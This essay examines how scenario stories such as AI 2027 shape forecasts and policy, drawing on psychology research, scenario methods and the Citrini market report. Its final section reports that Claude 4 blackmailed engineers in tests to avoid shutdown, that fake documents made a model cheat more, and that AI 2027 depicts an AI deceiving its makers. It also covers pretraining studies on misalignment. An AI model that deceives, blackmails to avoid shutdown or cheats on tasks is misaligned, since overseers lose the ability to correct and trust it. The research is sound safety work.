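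People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, and Tversky and Kahneman attribute this mistake to a causal link between the events. They asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second answer. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, so that one no longer helped to explain the other, only 29% made the mistake. Adding a motive had a similar effect. One group of students judged how likely it was that a suspect with a smuggling conviction had killed an employee for any reason. Another group judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and thought this more likely than the first group thought a killing for any reason. The effect was strongest for plausible motives that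 people wouldn't have thought of themselves.

AI 2027 gives motives for many of its events. These make each event easier to accept but the whole story less likely, because every motive is another detail that has to be true. For example, China's spies wait for a model worth stealing because they can probably steal only one, and the committee overseeing OpenBrain keeps its Agent-4 model running because DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is two months behind.

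Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter won or that Gerald Ford did. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought he was more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the participants knew the situations were hypothetical.

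Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. If that holds for AI 2027, the reasoning in its footnotes may contribute less to readers' belief than the scenes do.

None of these experiments shows that the higher estimate is less accurate. The forecasters' two answers about diplomatic relations can't both be right, but perhaps those who saw only the short question hadn't thought of Poland and guessed too low. Similarly, someone who has never considered how people could lose control of AI may underestimate the danger until a story describes how it could happen. To settle this, an experimenter would have to ask people to forecast events and then compare their estimates with what happened.

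### Stories made Tetlock's best forecasters worse

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a study in which experts predicted political and economic events over almost 20 years. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and change their minds more easily. The foxes made better forecasts. Tetlock then had some of the experts work through detailed scenarios.

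Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which experts forecast whether Canada would break up. The probabilities they first gave for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities for many branches, with different results for separatist parties, referendums and the economy, and the total rose to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for the foxes. When the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, the foxes didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs.

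The economist Bryan Caplan adds in *Mind Wide Open*, a post on his blog Bet On It, that the experts had raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen, and that the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. The hedgehogs did better because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities.

Tetlock found that experts' forecasts became less accurate after they imagined scenarios. This counts against sets of scenarios at least as much as against AI 2027, because his experts imagined many futures, as scenario consultants recommend. But his two exercises were about Canada, which stayed together, and the Japanese economy. Imagining change makes people expect more of it, which makes their forecasts less accurate when little happens. In a field that moves as fast as AI did in 2026, expecting more change might have made forecasts more accurate.

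### Absorbed readers argue less

The stories in these experiments were a few sentences long. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied what happens when people become absorbed in a longer one. They call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as a mixture of attention, emotion and mental images. In one of their stories, "Murder in the Mall", a psychiatric patient attacks a girl named Katie. Their questionnaire for measuring absorption had 11 general items, such as whether readers felt mentally involved, and four about images, such as whether they could picture Katie vividly (OnFiction, 2014).

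In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 participants, more absorbed readers held more beliefs consistent with the story afterwards and liked its protagonists more. In their second, with 69 participants, absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, from the Cambridge Faculty of English, points out that a story need not be fiction, and Green and Brock found that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made little difference.

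If labels matter so little, both sides of the argument over AI 2027 may have expected too much of them. Calling it "a work of fiction" won't stop readers from believing it, and neither will a footnote about medians. The finding about false notes is more worrying for a forecast, because forecasters need readers to find their mistakes. Harms and titotal found many mistakes, but they were reading as critics.

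A story about a murder in a mall is very different from AI 2027, which comes with a dashboard and research supplements, so the effect may not be the same size. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which they give one group of officials the story and another only the supplements, then ask both groups for probabilities.

### What a concrete story can catch

The AI Futures Project made its fullest case for using stories to test policies in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written while it was preparing Plan A. The group challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better, and considers it a serious warning sign if they can't.

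Writing a scenario can expose proposals that have little content. A writer who depicts "democratic, multinational development" of AGI has to describe an institution with members, voting rules and computers. Writing a scenario can also expose proposals that depend on a bad comparison. Governments have often retrained workers who lost their jobs to machines, so they might plan to do the same with AGI. A writer who follows those workers for a few years has to say which new jobs they take, and why the AI can't learn those jobs too.

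The group borrows another example from the essayist Gwern, who asks what America would do after it beat China to AGI. If it had a year before China caught up, it could hack Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. People can want to win the race without choosing among these options, and often do, but they would have to choose in order to write a story about the following year.

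In the most convincing example, the method changed the group's own plan. In the draft, America and China agreed to pause before either built a superhuman coder. Then the writers noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and their real policy priorities changed as well.

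The group also uses AI 2027 to test a policy of legal liability for AI companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned, while its Chinese competitor is two months behind. The prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. This is a fair point about one situation, but the group wrote the situation, and a supporter of liability may worry more about criminals misusing AI than about misaligned AI. The group accepts this reply. It thinks the debate should then turn to which future is more plausible, and that a policy meant to solve only part of the problem needn't solve all of it.

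Writers are supposed to ask at each step whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. A country that signs a treaty, for instance, will probably look for ways around it. A commenter objected that this question is useless for leaders such as Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the commenter to follow his moods more than America's interests. The group had allowed for irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it. But a story in which leaders act on impulse can go almost anywhere, so it is a weak test of a policy.

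The group acknowledges that scenarios have drawbacks. Nobody can comfortably write in a story that "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so readers can't tell which parts the author is sure of. Busy officials may not have time to read stories. Writing them can also make authors overconfident, since people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. The group considers anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. It thinks supplements and footnotes help readers see what is uncertain, but most readers of AI 2027 never opened the supplements.

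### What survives if the story is improbable?

A plan that requires inspections nobody can carry out has a problem, however unlikely the rest of the scenario is. The early steps of a forecast are also worth checking even when the ending is improbable, because their probability doesn't depend on what comes later.

A scenario can be a useful test of a policy even if the whole story is unlikely, as long as the part the test relies on is likely enough. Suppose AI 2027 had a 1% chance of happening roughly as written. The argument about liability depends only on a company not knowing whether its best model is safe while a competitor is close behind. An official who gives that combination a 30% chance should take the argument seriously.

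A story can also set a minimum probability for an outcome. If a story leads to a disaster through ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of that disaster is at least about 11%, because other paths may lead to it too. If there were five other paths with a 4% chance each, and no two of the six could both happen, the total would be about 31%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027 to show that it won't come true therefore say little about how likely the danger it describes is. Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but that they can be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities.

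One objection to narrative scenarios applies directly to the date in the title of AI 2027. A story makes an outcome that follows from a chain of probable steps seem likelier than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027 through such a chain, while any of the shocks it leaves out could cause a delay.

Officials often need the probability itself. Suppose a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of *L*. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1/*L*, so the loss has to be about nine times the cost if its chance is 11%, and about 33 times if its chance is 3%. The forecasters in Istanbul gave an estimate more than three times as high when the question included a cause, and an error of that size would reverse many such decisions. Such an error matters less for precautions that cost little compared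 with the loss, and AI 2027 presents most of its precautions as being of this kind.

### What else could a policymaker read?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* at about the same time as AI 2027. It contains five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The researchers began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. These include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether one developer is a year ahead. They treated each factor as true or false, which gave 512 combinations. They then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

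The Centre for Future Generations contrasts this method with Kokotajlo's 2021 post, which followed one timeline in detail. But the Centre's researchers drew ideas from the post and exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team.

The researchers exercise much of their judgement when they discard combinations, so the procedure is less objective than it looks when compared with writing one story. They removed futures in which America and China race without automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without it. Both governments arguably do so already. They also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered these less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. A reader who counts the remaining scenarios to judge how dangerous open models are would be misled.

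Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 for policymakers who want to test their assumptions. It builds five stories from six uncertainties. GO-Science leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each story and see what changes. GO-Science also warns that the real future will include elements of each story. A policy that helps in all five is a safer choice than one that helps only in AI 2027, but the five stories don't show how a minister should divide a budget among policies that each help in only one.

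A set of scenarios is also hard to prove wrong. In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues' program wrote eight possible futures for six countries, starting from the situation in January 2021. All three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years appear in the set. But five of the 15 possible pairs of countries are at war in the set, and an official reading it in 2021 would have had no way to tell which wars to prepare for. The researchers also knew about the three wars when they built the program.

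Surveys have the opposite strengths. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviews them along with other methods. Language models drafted the report, and researchers directed and checked the work. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap exists because companies would also have to adopt the machines, but rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy. The experts Tetlock studied barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes an equal chance, and they did worse than simple extrapolation.

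| Format | What a policymaker can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast story | How events could lead to one another, with dates to check | The odds, and the other paths |
| Set of scenarios | Whether a policy works in different futures | Which futures deserve the most attention |
| Expert survey | Rough odds that cover every path | The reasons, and what would change the odds |
| Assessment such as METR's at Anthropic | What is happening now | What will happen next |

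Sarma and colleagues think officials underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of something whether their decisions would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. They also want governments to plan for early AGI much as armies plan for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. And they want officials to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself or AI that automates more than half of AI research. By Redwood Research's figures, AI could arguably do the first by late 2026, at least on tasks that are easy to check.

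The Centre for Future Generations recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections. The AI Futures Project did something similar by publishing probabilities alongside its story, but it modelled only one path in detail, and the Centre would want several. Most people read the story rather than the probabilities. An official briefing could put the probabilities and alternative paths on the first page and the story in an appendix.

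More stories would not necessarily widen the debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that three influential accounts of AI each present the future as more or less fixed and so make some policies seem pointless. The accounts are a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen in praise of technology, and one by a research institute concerned with present harms. AI 2027 follows the same pattern, since nearly everything in it depends on a handful of people at one company and in the White House. But Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed texts rather than officials, so their study can't show that anyone rejected a policy because of a story.

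### The story that frightened investors

In February 2026, a story about AI had a more visible effect than AI 2027 ever had. The investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a report by James van Geelen and Alap Shah in which AI agents replace well-paid office workers. Companies produce more, but the people who lost their jobs can't afford to buy what the companies make. Travel booking sites fail first, followed by businesses that offer financial advice, tax preparation and routine legal work. Workers can no longer pay their mortgages and software companies can't repay their loans, so the banks and funds that lent to them get into trouble too. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the American stock market falls 38% from its peak.

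People viewed the report millions of times, and journalists blamed it for a fall in the share prices of large technology and financial companies. Yet van Geelen and Shah had called it a thought exercise and warned that it was a scenario, not a prediction. Some readers made the opposite mistake with AI 2027, taking its forecast for a planning exercise. In both cases readers paid limited attention to the label, much as Green and Brock's experiments would suggest.

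Share prices could have fallen without investors believing the story. An investor who raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by three percentage points would value shares about 1% less (0.03 × 0.38 ≈ 0.011). Others may have sold because they expected everyone else to. Investors acted on the story before anyone had established whether its economics made sense, and critics soon argued that they didn't. If companies keep producing more, somebody receives the income, and the story has to explain why those people neither spend nor invest it. Investors who hear a good objection a week later can buy their shares back, but a government can't so easily reverse a law or end a race with another country.

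### Could stories about bad AI produce bad AI?

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that publishing AI 2027 could help cause what it warns about. Language models learn from text, and AI 2027 is a long text about an AI that deceives its makers. A future model might learn from such stories how a superintelligence is supposed to behave, and then behave that way.

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, that later training matters much more than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In later training, developers teach the model to behave well and solve difficult problems. The group pointed out that Claude 4 acted like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained, not like the Terminator. It also cited an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents about Claude cheating on tasks made the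 model cheat more, but even simple later training removed most of the effect. The group added that one more story would make almost no difference, and that if the worry turned out to be justified, companies could filter their training data or add stories about good AI.

Later evidence has weakened the first argument. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated this for Anthropic and concluded that the safety training had left gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. It behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. A commenter on the group's post had similarly suggested that a model in unfamiliar situations would act like characters from books in its training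 data.

The most direct test comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI, then tested them on thousands of situations, each with one good and one bad choice. Their example question comes from AI 2027, where a model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

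| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, topics in the added documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave somewhat worse. But adding a large number of documents about AI behaving badly had only a small effect, and none on topics the documents didn't cover. After the usual later training, models trained on these extra documents even made fewer bad choices than models trained on ordinary web text. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so a large model acting on its own might respond differently.

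The experiment supports the group's point about scale. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text, or roughly 5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). If AI 2027 were 100,000 tokens long, that would equal 50,000 copies. Retellings of the scenario also add text, but probably not that much.

Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about the behaviour Anthropic wanted, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The improvement lasted through later training. Companies that worry about AI 2027 can therefore do more by adding such stories to the training data than by asking people to stop writing about AIs that behave badly.
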